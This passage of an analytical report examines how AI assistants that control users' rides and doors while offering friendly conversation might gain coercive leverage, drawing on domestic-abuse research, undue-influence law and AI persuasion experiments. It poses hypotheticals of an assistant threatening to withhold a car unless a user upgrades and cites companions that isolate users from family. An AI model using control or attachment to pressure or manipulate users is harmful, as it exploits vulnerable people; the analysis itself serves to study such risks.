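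One theory in Strube's review suggests how need could turn into attachment. People who have put a lot into a relationship may keep trying to make it work so that their earlier effort isn't wasted. A woman who first stayed because she could not afford the rent might, years later, tell herself that she stayed out of devotion. Ana might do something similar if she had put up with several price rises because the taxis were poor. But she could also tell herself, truthfully, that she had no choice, which she could believe without being fond of the assistant.

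### What changes when people get practical help

If practical need is a large part of an abuser's hold, help with housing, money and transport should weaken it. Rhatigan (2002), in *Effect of Received Social Support on Battered Women's Commitment*, asked 51 women in nine shelters what help they had received from the people around them. Women who had received more material help and services were less committed to their abusive relationships. Advice, expressions of concern and time spent together were not associated with commitment.

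This pattern fits the idea that practical ties matter, but it has other explanations. Women who have already decided to leave may ask for more practical help, or their relatives may be more willing to offer it. Rhatigan expected material help to work by improving women's alternatives, but the data did not support this. The 2006 study also had 51 participants, so the two papers may be about the same women and, if so, should count as one piece of evidence.

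A randomised trial avoids the first problem, because the researchers decide who receives help. Sullivan and Bybee (1999, *Reducing violence using community-based advocacy for women with abusive partners*) recruited 278 women leaving a shelter and gave about half of them an advocate for ten weeks. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates such programmes, the advocates were trained undergraduates who spent four to six hours a week helping each woman find what she needed, such as a home, a job, childcare or legal aid. The other women received no services from the project.

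The researchers interviewed the women six times over two years and kept in touch with 95% of them on average, a high rate for people who often have to move. Women who had worked with an advocate had less trouble obtaining resources and experienced less violence than those who had not, and more than twice as many of them experienced no violence during the two years.

An earlier trial of the same programme, with 141 women, was less encouraging. CrimeSolutions reports that six months later, the two groups did not differ significantly in further violence or in whether women were still involved with the men who had abused them. Rhatigan, reviewing the same line of research, writes that women with advocates were more successful in ending the relationship if they wanted to. Both could be true, since the group averages include women who didn't want to leave. CrimeSolutions rates this programme as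 promising but advocacy in general as ineffective at reducing physical abuse.

Whether someone leaves is an incomplete measure of another person's power over her. A woman who could afford to leave might stay but refuse demands she once had to accept. Emerson defined power by the resistance it could overcome, so her partner would have less power even though the relationship continued. Similarly, a reliable night taxi might reduce the company's leverage over Ana even if she kept her subscription.

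The advocates also offered empathy and company, so the trials don't isolate practical help. They also don't test whether emotional and practical ties reinforce each other. If Ana's ties do so as in the earlier example, free and equally good practical services would cut the leverage over her by $310 a month, from $340 to $30. For a customer with the same needs but no fondness for the assistant, they would cut it by only $250. A trial could look for a similar difference by checking whether an advocate helped women who still loved their partners more than women who didn't, but neither main trial divided its participants in this way.

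### When an abuser operates the machine

In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *Woman Says Ex Used BMW's App to Stalk Her*, drawing on a Forbes investigation, described an American driver it called Jane. Her BMW's windows had opened, letting rain soak the interior. At other times the engine started or the boot opened for no apparent reason. Jane then realised that her former husband, who had threatened her with violence, still had access to the car's phone app, which also showed him where she was.

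The car was not in her former husband's name, and Jane says she gave investigators proof that she owned it, along with police reports, her divorce decree and a protective order. She says staff at her local showroom still told her they could not remove him and that she would have to buy another car. She paid off the $10,000 she owed on the BMW and bought a replacement. Her former husband is now in jail for threatening her and pointing a gun at her.

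BMW gave a different account. A spokesman said that its support staff have a procedure for removing a hostile person's access, that headquarters had no record of a call from Jane's area, and that showrooms operate independently. In its published American guidance, the company promises to complete qualifying requests within two business days of receiving the documents. Even if the procedure works well, it did not help Jane, who went to the showroom and, by her account, was told that nothing could be done.

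Jane owned and drove the car, but her former husband could open its windows. His power came entirely from an account that remained active after the marriage ended. The car had no relationship with Jane, and her affection for him had presumably ended. The case therefore provides no evidence about reinforcement, but it does show why leverage belongs to whoever directs a system.

In another case, reported in September 2026 by Tech Times UK's *Woman's Abusive Ex Remotely Controlled Her Tesla's Speed, Temperature and Locks*, a Sydney man used his former partner's Tesla app to change the car's settings and harass her. A court convicted him of 30 domestic violence offences. Australia's online safety regulator has also heard of abusers locking car doors remotely and using kill switches to stop a partner from travelling beyond a certain distance, according to GC News' *eSafety warns smart car features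 can be misused in domestic violence*.

Features that let someone monitor or control another person's car remotely are common. *Connected cars pose domestic and family violence risks, UNSW report warns* (Australasian Lawyer, 2026) describes a University of New South Wales study of 15 car brands sold in Australia. Remote unlocking or access was available on 87% of the cars examined, remote climate control on 80%, and alerts when the car leaves a set area on 60%. These figures measure how widely the features are available, not how often they are misused, and most remote unlocking is harmless. But the researchers also found that a driver who discovers a feature is being misused may have no way to switch it off.

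*Still unsafe* (2026), a paper on women's safety online, describes abusers who remotely change a home's heating or water temperature to make their victims doubt their own minds, and others who use banking apps to watch or restrict spending. It attributes this partly to designers who assumed a "harmonious household". In *Safeguarding the “Internet of Things” for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence*, Brown, Harkin and Tanczer (2024) examined 13 smart devices for ways an abuser could misuse them. They found weaknesses that several devices shared, and concluded that makers could fix many of them cheaply.

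An assistant like Ana's could give a controlling relative more than any of these devices does. Suppose her son set it up and still holds the main account. He could see where the car takes her and whether the front door has opened. If he could also read her evening conversations, he would know what she feared and whether she was planning to move out. She would presumably confide more in a friendlier assistant. Friendliness and access control would then together increase his power over her, even if she would not pay a dollar more to keep the assistant.

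### Undue influence

The law also recognizes undue influence, which needs no violence. It is excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and produces an unfair result. FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* reproduces section 15610.70, which lists four things for courts to consider. The table applies them to an invented case. Ana's assistant drives her home from hospital late at night and, on the way, persuades her to sign a five-year contract at twice the price, adding that it would hate to lose her.

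| What the court considers | Some of the evidence the section lists | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of the victim | Illness, disability, isolation, dependency | She is unwell, cannot drive and has no other way home |
| Apparent authority of the influencer | Being a care provider, an expert or a family member | The assistant pays her bills and advises her on them |
| Tactics | "Controlling necessaries of life"; "use of affection, intimidation, or coercion"; haste or secrecy | It controls her journey, appeals to her fondness and asks her to sign at once |
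| Fairness of the result | Economic consequences; value received for the money | She pays double for the same service |

The section puts control over necessities and the use of affection in the same list of tactics, so it is unusually close to Ana's situation. But it does not require both or give extra weight to a case that has both. In *Undue Influence Updated*, a 2019 training course for adult protection workers, Quinn and Heisler explain that judges must consider all four factors, though not all need to be present and none counts for more than another. An unfair result is not enough by itself to prove undue influence. California's lawmakers thought courts should consider both tactics, but the law does not establish that each makes the other stronger.

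Quinn and Heisler describe a criminal case, *People v. Brock*, in which one man gave the victim both companionship and practical help. The victim was over 65, had an anxiety disorder and needed someone to manage his money and do his shopping. Brock, whom he had met at a law office, drove him around, travelled with him at the victim's expense and helped him through anxiety attacks. They exchanged more than 2,500 phone calls over eight years. Brock kept asking for money, and if the victim didn't write a cheque, Brock would fill one in and hound him until he signed it. The victim lost $600,000.

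A trial court convicted Brock of theft and financial abuse of an elder. In 2006 an appeal court ruled that the definition of undue influence then in force, which dated from 1872, was too vague to support a criminal conviction, and nobody retried him. The case suggests how the two ties might work together, since a man who calls his driver during anxiety attacks has a strong reason not to quarrel with him about money. However, the victim also had a cognitive disorder obvious even to people without medical training, and Brock lied to him and badgered him, so no one can say how much of the $600,000 was due to the friendship.

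California's later, four-factor definition took effect in 2014. Quinn and Heisler note that contract disputes still use the 1872 wording, which covers taking a "grossly oppressive and unfair advantage of another's necessities or distress". If Ana challenged her five-year contract as an ordinary customer, this older rule would probably apply. It is a better fit for a company that exploits her need to get home than for one that exploits her fondness for its assistant, though it also covers the abuse of someone's confidence.

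Two of their other observations are relevant to Ana. Undue influence is usually gradual, and people subject to it often take the influencer's side, so a deployer could not rule it out by asking customers whether they were happy. However, people who understand what they are doing and decide freely may give their property to anyone they like, even if their relatives think it foolish. A user who pays a high price for an assistant because she enjoys its company has not necessarily been wronged.

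### Gifts to carers

Because affection and pressure are hard to tell apart afterwards, California sometimes requires the recipient of a gift to prove that it was freely given. In *Bernard v. Foley* (2006), the Supreme Court of California explained that when a dependent adult leaves property to a "care custodian" (someone who provides them with health or social services), the law presumes that the carer obtained it improperly. To keep it, the carer must provide clear and convincing evidence to the contrary, and their own testimony is not enough.

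Carmel Bosco, a childless widow, spent the last two months of her life in the home of two old friends, James Foley and Ann Erman. They fed her, bathed her and applied her medication. Three days before she died, she changed her trust so that they would share what remained after other gifts. Neither had appeared in any earlier version, and her relatives sued.

Foley argued that he and Erman had only done what good friends do, and earlier rulings supported him. In one, a court let a neighbour inherit from an elderly woman after he and his partner, whom she called "her boys", had visited her, driven her to the doctor and paid her bills for years. The court reasoned that the presumption was meant for people who enter someone's life through their work as carers, not for friends whose care grew out of the friendship. The Supreme Court of California rejected this distinction. It held that the presumption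 applied to Foley and Erman because they had provided substantial, continuing health care, and Bosco's change to the trust failed.

California's legislature has since restored part of the exception. Under section 21362 of the state's Probate Code, which applies from 2011, an unpaid carer is not a care custodian if the friendship began at least 90 days before the care, at least six months before the death, and before any admission to a hospice. As longstanding friends, Foley and Erman would have had a good chance of meeting this test if a court accepted that Bosco had not paid them.

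The change suggests that lawmakers did not think affection always makes control more dangerous, since they exempted close friends. They treat an old friendship as an innocent explanation for a gift, but are suspicious if the person was a paid carer before becoming a friend, or had been a friend for only a few weeks. Ana's assistant is much more like the paid carer, because it had no friendship with her before the service began and the company that makes it friendly also charges for the service.

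The presumption doesn't depend on affection either, so it would apply even to a carer the patient disliked. It is based on the opportunity that care creates and the difficulty of finding out what happened in private. The second reason would be weaker for an AI assistant if the company kept complete records of what the assistant said to Ana and a court could obtain them.

### Therapists with a second role

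The American Psychological Association's ethics code bars psychologists from taking on a second role with a client if it could reasonably be expected to impair their work or to risk exploiting or harming the client, so they have to consider the risk before any harm occurs. A therapist who became a client's landlord would be a clear example. The client might put up with poor therapy for fear of losing her flat, or pay too much rent because she could not face finding another therapist.

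The code allows some second roles. A psychologist in a small town may have to buy bread from a client, which is acceptable if it is unlikely to do harm. The code forbids all sexual relationships with current clients. The rule thus depends on what the second role is, which suggests that a therapist-like assistant that also plays music raises less concern than one that also controls a front door. However, the rule is a precaution based on professional experience and does not measure how much one role adds to the other.

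### How far the comparison holds

Violence is the most important difference between an abusive partner and Ana's assistant. IWPR describes hiding keys and bus passes as tactics backed by violence or the threat of it, and many women hide abuse from friends because they fear retaliation. Someone with savings, a job and no love left for her partner may still stay because he has said he will kill her if she leaves. If Ana cancels her subscription, the company will at worst send her repeated emails. How long people stay with abusers is therefore no guide to how long customers would tolerate a bad assistant. Children and a shared home also tie couples together in ways that a subscription does not.

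Intent also differs. An abuser restricts his partner to control her, whereas a deployer may want only a monthly fee. It has no obvious reason to stop Ana seeing her sister, though it might welcome the last taxi firm closing. Companies can still cause harm without bad intent, as USASF did when it mistakenly disabled thousands of borrowers' cars. But a company that causes harm through error or indifference has less reason to resist when someone points it out than one that intends it, and it has to answer to regulators and to customers who can compare their experiences.

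A company might keep a user's attachment more easily than an abuser keeps a partner's. Rusbult and Martz found less commitment among women who had suffered more severe abuse, which is unsurprising because the person they loved was also the person hurting them. Ana's assistant, however, could stay as kind as ever while the company behind it raised the price. She might blame the company and stay fond of the assistant, so bad treatment would weaken her attachment less. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by raising the price of a warm assistant and a businesslike one and seeing whom users blame.

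A company can talk to a million customers at once and test which message makes them accept a higher price. None of the human cases has this scale, and Brock had to spend eight years with one man. Monitoring also becomes easier, because Ana's assistant needs her destination to take her there and keeps the record, whereas an abuser has to follow his partner or check her phone. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) suggests that lasting memory and the appearance of expertise could deepen the imbalance between an AI and its user. The paper turns ideas from coercive-control research into labels for judging what AI agents write, covering isolation, secrecy, surveillance, restricted autonomy and dependency. The labels were designed to catch agents that help people manipulate one another, and the paper presents them as a testing tool, not a clinical description of abuse.

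## Whether control over needed things makes an AI more persuasive

The company behind Ana's assistant could use it to persuade her, for instance to buy a more expensive plan or to vote against a tax on robotaxis. The assistant's control over her car might make her more willing to agree, or it might make her suspicious of its suggestions.

Persuasion can change what a person believes or what she does, and either can happen without the other. Ana might decide that the expensive plan is good value but never get round to buying it. Fear of losing her ride might also make her buy a plan she considers a waste of money, but it can hardly convince her that the plan is good value.

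### Why people go along with a request

Kelman's *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006) summarises a model of influence he developed in the 1950s. In compliance, a person goes along with a request to gain a reward or avoid a punishment that someone else controls. In identification, she does so to maintain a relationship that forms part of how she sees herself. In internalisation, she accepts an idea because it fits her own values, usually after hearing it from someone she finds credible.

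| Process | What gives the source influence | When the change shows | Why Ana might buy the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Control over things she needs | When the source can see what she does | She fears losing her ride |
| Identification | She likes it | When she has the relationship in mind | She wants to please the assistant |
| Internalisation | She finds it credible | Whenever the subject touches her values | It has convinced her that the plan saves money |

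In an experiment published in 1958, Kelman tested the model on Black first-year college students, who heard a recorded interview about the US Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. Some heard a speaker who could supply or withhold things they needed, while others heard a likeable speaker, a credible one, or one with none of these qualities. Every student then answered one questionnaire that would go to the speaker, one that only reminded them of him, and one that did neither.

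Students who had heard the powerful speaker moved towards his view only when he would see their answers. The likeable speaker's influence required only a reminder, and the credible speaker's required neither a reminder nor that he see the answers. By this logic, controlling access should help a company most with behaviour it can observe. It can see whether Ana buys the plan but not how she votes, so fear of losing her ride might lead her to buy the plan without changing her vote. She might be less sure of her privacy if she had told the assistant about her politics.

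An earlier experiment by Kelman suggests that pressure can even make people less likely to change their minds. School pupils heard an argument about comic books that went against their opinions, then wrote essays. Strong encouragement and a guaranteed reward led more of them to support the argument in their essays, but pupils given more freedom changed their opinions more.

### What a threat does to liking

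*The Bases of Social Power* (French and Raven, 1959) divides influence more finely, into five kinds. Reward power rests on the ability to reward, and coercive power on the ability to punish. Legitimate power rests on a belief that someone has the right to give instructions, as a judge does. Referent power comes from identifying with someone, and expert power from believing that they know more. Ana's assistant could have all five, because it sends her car, could refuse to send it, enforces rules she accepted, keeps her company and knows about her bills.

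French and Raven expected people to be more attracted to someone who rewards them and less attracted to someone who coerces them. They also expected coercion to provoke resistance, though less if the person being coerced thinks it legitimate. Ana would probably not mind a car that would not move until she fastened her seat belt. French and Raven acknowledged that most of their hypotheses had not yet been tested systematically.

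Their account of how strong a threat is can be written as a formula:

strength of a threat = harm threatened × (chance of harm after refusing − chance of harm after agreeing)

Suppose being stranded tonight would do Ana $60 worth of harm, counting both money and trouble. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the car won't come if she refuses to upgrade, and a 10% chance even if she agrees, because cars sometimes fail. Refusing therefore adds $60 × 0.8, or $48, of expected harm, and she should give in if the upgrade costs less than that. If a taxi would reduce the harm to $15, refusing adds only $12. French and Raven add that a threatened person wants to get away altogether, so a threat works only if something keeps her there. For Ana, that would be the lack of a night taxi and the trouble of replacing her lock.

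One prediction is that control makes Ana comply more than the assistant's friendliness and good arguments would alone. The rival prediction is that once she notices the control, she likes and trusts the assistant less, and its friendliness and arguments have less effect on her. Psychologists call part of this response reactance, the resistance people feel when they notice their freedom being restricted.

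Both could be true of the same assistant, depending on how it uses its control. A car that arrives every night is a kind of reward, which should make Ana fonder of the assistant unless she sees it as just the service she pays for. French and Raven thought that withholding a reward would ordinarily feel like a punishment, so after a year of reliable cars, a refusal would presumably feel like one to her.

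### How persuasive conversation is without control

An AI can change people's minds without controlling anything they need. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

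The models moved opinion by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. The number of checkable claims best predicted how persuasive a model would be, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

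Techniques that sound more personal had less effect. Telling the model about the participant's views or background added only 0.4 points on average. Deep canvassing, a method political campaigners use to draw out people's own experiences, persuaded people less than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found similar results when it compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. The models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. When the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters' own, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

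The slower, terser AI also left people feeling less understood, by about 7 points out of 100, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of information from that of rapport. But ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned fell more, by nearly 12 points. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

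Ana's friendship with her assistant may still give it influence, since everyone in these experiments was talking to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trials, described earlier, let people get to know a chatbot, but their main results concern attachment.

### From opinions to actions

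A company selling Ana an upgrade cares more about whether she buys it than what she thinks of it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked to an AI for about seven minutes, and in most of the conversations the AI tried to win support for a real petition. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with conversations on neutral topics.

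Supplying facts about the issue was the AI's best strategy for changing opinions but the least effective of eight for getting people to sign the petition, raising signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. If buying works like signing, an assistant would most easily sell upgrades to people who already like the service.

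That is a big "if", because signing a petition is free and a better plan costs money every month. Hackenburg and colleagues did test a small payment in their experiments with human experts, by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, people who had talked to the AI did not give a detectably larger share of a new bonus.

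Sounding authoritative did not make chatbots more persuasive in a smaller experiment on charitable giving. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) gave 360 people one of eight chatbots whose language was authoritative or submissive, optimistic or pessimistic, and emotional or rational. The chatbot's overall personality had no effect on people's decisions to donate. People who thought the chatbot was trustworthy and competent gave more, though generous people may judge a chatbot more kindly. The experiment also tested only an authoritative tone, which is different from real control over a person's car or door.

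Controlling something people need could also help an AI persuade them by giving it an audience. The large political experiments paid people to talk, and the researchers question how many would have such a conversation unpaid. Ana spends twenty minutes in the car several times a week, and each ride is longer than the typical 14-minute conversation with the AI in the contest with the debaters. The company could reach her more often than a campaign could, without threatening her. She could ignore the AI by putting on headphones, though, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations build up a larger effect.

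### Robots that gave orders and robots that helped

Experiments with robots come closer to Ana's situation, because some of the robots threatened people, took charge or handled money. Those from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) note in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* that researchers then mainly studied responses to preset behaviour, sometimes with a hidden person operating the robot. These robots could not have persuaded Ana in conversation as a current model might.

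*The Dominant Robot* (Roubroeks, Ham and Midden, 2010) found that threatening robots caused reactance, especially when the robot's goals conflicted with the person's own. This suggests that an assistant would provoke reactance if it threatened Ana to sell her something, since she wants to spend less and the company wants her to spend more.

Making a robot more lifelike doesn't reliably soften this resistance. *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (Ghazali et al., 2018) compared persuasion by an artificial agent that was not a robot, a robot that only spoke and blinked, and a robot that also moved its head and changed its expression. In a related paper, *Poker Face Influence*, the robot with minimal social cues triggered less reactance, possibly because pressure feels more personal when it comes from something that seems like a person.

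The most relevant of the older experiments varied both a robot's role and its use of money. Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, had the humanoid robot Pepper help people with difficult memory and attention tasks. According to University of Toronto Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, the study had 32 volunteers. Pepper ran the experiment alone for half of them and assisted a human in charge for the rest. Each person gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and could then change the answer. In one round Pepper offered money for right answers, and in another it took money away for wrong ones.

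The robot Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than as a boss. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* gives a persuasion rate of around 60% for both sexes when Pepper was a helper, compared with about 45% for women and 25% for men when it was in charge. Pepper was also more persuasive when it offered rewards than when it imposed penalties. Saunderson suspects that people did not accept a robot as a legitimate authority, which fits French and Raven's view that legitimacy reduces resistance.

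These results weakly support the prediction that visible control backfires. Each role had only 16 people, so the separate figures for men and women rest on very few volunteers. Pepper handled money in every round, so the experiment cannot show whether control over money made it more persuasive than no control. Volunteers were also penalised for wrong answers, so one who ignored Pepper and answered correctly lost nothing, whereas Ana would lose her ride for refusing.

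*Persuasive Social Robots using Reward/Coercion Strategies* (2020) reports another experiment, with 90 people, in which a robot persuaded people to choose a less desirable option over a better one. People's opinions of the robot did not differ between the reward and coercion strategies, which is some evidence against French and Raven's theory that coercion should make people like the robot less. The results were preliminary, and coercion mild enough for a laboratory may not do much to change people's opinions of a robot.

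### Following a robot without a threat

People sometimes trust robots too much even when the robots have no power over them. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, which it did badly for half of them. Smoke and an alarm then simulated a fire, and all 26 followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in. The robot didn't control the exits, so people seem to have followed it because they were in a hurry and assumed it knew the way. Some may also have guessed the fire was part of an experiment.

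Booth and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, put a robot outside a locked university dormitory and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did so. When the robot appeared to be delivering food, 16 of 21 let it in. The students controlled the door and the robot asked to come in, the reverse of Ana's position. But the experiment shows that a polite request with a plausible reason can persuade people to take a security risk.

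Both experiments are small, and neither varied how much people liked the robot, but they suggest that an assistant might not need to threaten people to get them to comply. Ana is used to following the assistant's instructions about where to stand and which car to get into, and she might accept a suggestion about her subscription in the same way.

### Robots that run on language models

Robots can generate their own arguments, but studies of how well they persuade have so far been very small. In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* (Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues, 2025), the robot Pepper used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to discuss three imaginary decisions with each of 12 people, who divided money between charities, school hours between subjects and a meal between ingredients. Pepper then argued for whichever option had received the least.

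People followed the robot Pepper's suggestions in 22 of 36 attempts, but their general attitudes to the topics showed no sign of changing. One participant followed all three suggestions, then told the interviewer that Pepper was not persuasive at all. So asking Ana whether the assistant influences her might not reveal much. However, the study had no comparison group, and the meal was imaginary, so changing it had no consequences. Some people may have followed the suggestions out of politeness.

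A follow-up suggests that a firmer manner might be more persuasive. In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) used GPT-3.5 to write the part of a robot urging a reluctant patient to attend physiotherapy. The 27 people who rated the dialogues thought that assertive and expressive robots were more persuasive. However, they were judging someone else's conversation, and no actual patient had to decide anything. The model was also instructed to be assertive "without being too aggressive", so the result is weak evidence about the effect of threats.

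Friendliness may backfire when an AI makes a mistake. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* describes research at Drexel University in which people trusted and relied on a robot less after it made errors, whether or not it used social gestures. Exploratory results suggested that people took an expressive robot's mistakes more as a personal wrong than as a technical fault. Ana might likewise forgive a silent car for failing to arrive but feel let down by an assistant she had confided in the night before.

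### A threat and a friendly suggestion

Suppose the company wants Ana to move to a plan that costs $20 more a month. One version of the assistant tells her, when she is far from home late at night, that it won't send a car unless she upgrades. Another version waits until she is at her front door and, during the few seconds the lock takes to respond, cheerfully says that the better plan would suit her and offers to switch her over.

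The threat could easily work that night. By the earlier calculation it is worth $48 to her, more than the first month's cost of the plan. The experiments on robots give little reason to doubt that a stranded person would give in, because their volunteers risked a little money or nothing. But compliance lasts only as long as the pressure does. Ana could cancel the next morning, complain or start looking for another service, and in some circumstances a court might find undue influence.

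The suggestion would probably persuade her less often on any one evening, but the company could repeat it without losing her goodwill. It is more like the helpful Pepper than the Pepper in charge, and it gives her little reason to feel that anyone is restricting her freedom. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments on replies to users' goodbyes, a hint also put people off a chatbot less than a more forceful reply did.

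Over several months, the friendly suggestion therefore seems likely to sell more upgrades that people keep. This inference is reasonable but tentative, because none of the experiments behind it compared these two requests or withheld anything people badly needed. The evidence that threats cause resentment is stronger than the evidence that resentment would make Ana leave. If she had no other way to get home, she might resent the assistant but keep paying.

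It is also unclear whether a suggestion is more persuasive when the assistant makes it while she waits for the door to unlock. The wait guarantees the assistant a moment of her attention, and relief at getting home might make her more agreeable. But if she suspects that the lock opens faster for people who say yes, the suggestion also becomes a threat, even in a cheerful voice. A company could test this by making the same offer to half its customers at the door and to the other half ten minutes later, when they are inside.

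## The argument that relationship and control reinforce each other

The case for stricter limits on assistants like Ana's than on chatbots like her neighbour's has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Control over access leaves the user with few good alternatives.
2. Friendly conversation makes the user attached to the system and inclined to trust it.
3. Need and attachment each strengthen the effect of the other.
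4. Someone is able and inclined to use the resulting leverage.

Therefore, such systems call for stricter limits than chat-only AI.

Premise 1 is too broad. Someone with a spare key loses little when an assistant refuses to open their door, so the premise holds only for people whose other options are poor, such as Ana, who can't get a taxi at night. Premise 2 is true of some users, although in the trials a friendlier chatbot increased attachment only modestly. Nobody has tested premise 3 directly.

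### What follows if the premises are true

The conclusion does not need premise 3. Even if Ana's ties add up without reinforcing each other, the company still has $280 a month of leverage over her, compared with $30 over her neighbour, and that is a reason to be stricter with the company.

Premise 3 matters more for deciding what kind of limit to set. If the ties only add up, a regulator could write one rule for anyone who controls a front door, with or without a conversational assistant, and another for friendly chatbots. Both rules would apply to Ana's assistant, and the combination would not need its own rule. If the ties reinforce each other, a level of friendliness that is acceptable in a chatbot could be too much in an assistant that also controls a door.

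To reach its conclusion, the argument also needs the premise that the limits would do more good than harm. A service can have a lot of leverage because it is very good, so a limit that reduces that leverage might take away something the user values. People who cannot drive have the most reason to question this premise.

### How need and attachment could strengthen each other

One way control could strengthen the relationship is by keeping Ana talking to the assistant because she needs a car. Her attachment could then grow, as participants' attachment did in the month-long chatbot trials, even if she enjoyed the conversations less. But this would happen only if the assistant talks during her journeys. A car whose assistant stays silent until a passenger presses an icon could take her home every night without adding any conversation.

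Attachment could also discourage Ana from looking for alternatives. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a new taxi firm would improve her best alternative by $50 a month. Over a year, looking is worth 0.3 × $50 × 12, or $180, to her. The phone calls and trial rides would take time and trouble that she values at $100, which leaves an expected gain of $80. A customer with no feelings about her supplier would look. But if looking feels disloyal, and Ana would pay $90 to avoid that feeling, she won't. If there is such a firm, the company keeps $50 a month of leverage it would otherwise have lost. Ana's neighbour might feel just as disloyal, but she can already replace everything practical for free, so her reluctance gives the company no extra leverage.

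Some AI companions encourage this feeling. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described companions that presented the relationship as unique and irreplaceable, and some that said family or friends would not understand the user. For someone like Ana, family and friends may also be the people who offer lifts.

Trust could have a similar effect. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who controls a patient's access to prescription drugs and also shapes how the patient understands her own health. Ana might ask her assistant whether any taxis run at night. If it wrongly says no and she believes it, she will think her alternatives are worse than they are.

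Private disclosures could show a company when refusing a service would hurt the user most. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* that people who treat an AI as a confidant may tell it more, and that it can store what they say indefinitely and make it available to companies. Suppose Ana mentions that she is dreading Thursday's scan and that her sister, who usually drives her in an emergency, is away. The company now knows that she has no alternative on Thursday. This doesn't increase what she would give up to keep her ride that day, but it lets the company time its demands for when she most needs the ride. The company can learn some of this without any friendship, because the booking already shows a trip to the hospital, but it learns about her fear and her sister's absence from the conversation.

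Attachment may lead people to give up control they already have. People in romantic relationships with chatbots can change their partner's behaviour through prompts and settings. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of such relationships, found that participants felt less comfortable using this power as the bond deepened, and willingly gave it up to keep the relationship authentic. Ana might likewise let her assistant keep permissions that she would withdraw from an ordinary app.

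Some evidence shows that practical dependence and attachment occur together. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts. Of these, 192 expressed practical dependence, such as having built a work routine around the model, and 402 expressed attachment. Attachment appeared in 48% of the posts that expressed practical dependence and in 24% of the rest.

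We would expect this pattern if practical need and attachment reinforced each other, but longer posts would also produce it because they have room for more complaints. Heavy use could also cause both the need and the attachment. The posts came from people upset enough to protest, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users.

Sharma and colleagues studied a much larger and less selective sample, 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to rate how likely each conversation was to lead the user to false beliefs, value judgements that were not really their own, or actions at odds with their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The risk was higher when users showed more attachment to the AI, and when they relied on it more to function in daily life. The study examined each factor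 separately, so it doesn't show whether the link between attachment and risk is stronger among people who rely on the AI.

### Why the two might not reinforce each other

If Ana notices the company using its control to pressure her, she may react against it. Threatening robots provoked this kind of resistance in earlier experiments, and Ana might quickly lose the affection she had developed over months of conversation if the assistant refused her a ride. The leverage over her would then be less than $280. But this depends on her noticing the pressure, and a reliable car gives her little reason to think about who could stop it.

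Ana might also come to see the assistant as a utility, like her electricity supplier. *Servant by default?* (2023) surveyed 729 frequent users of conversational AI such as Alexa and found that they saw the relationship more as master and assistant, or as an exchange, than as companionship. Someone who thinks this way may judge a car service mainly by its price and punctuality, however friendly it sounds. But the survey predates Alexa+ and its open-ended conversations. Usefulness can also lead to attachment, and some #Keep4o posts described losing GPT-4o as if a trusted colleague had been taken away.

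People may also be more careful when they can see that a lot is at stake. *Navigating Toward AI* (Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman, 2026) reports on an American Foundation for the Blind survey of 1,735 American adults. Many participants welcomed alerts and directions from AI but hesitated to let it make decisions in complicated surroundings. One participant would not trust AI for crossing a street but thought it might be useful for announcing a kerb. Someone with this attitude might keep a spare key because the assistant controls the door, which would reduce the company's leverage before the person grew fond of the assistant.

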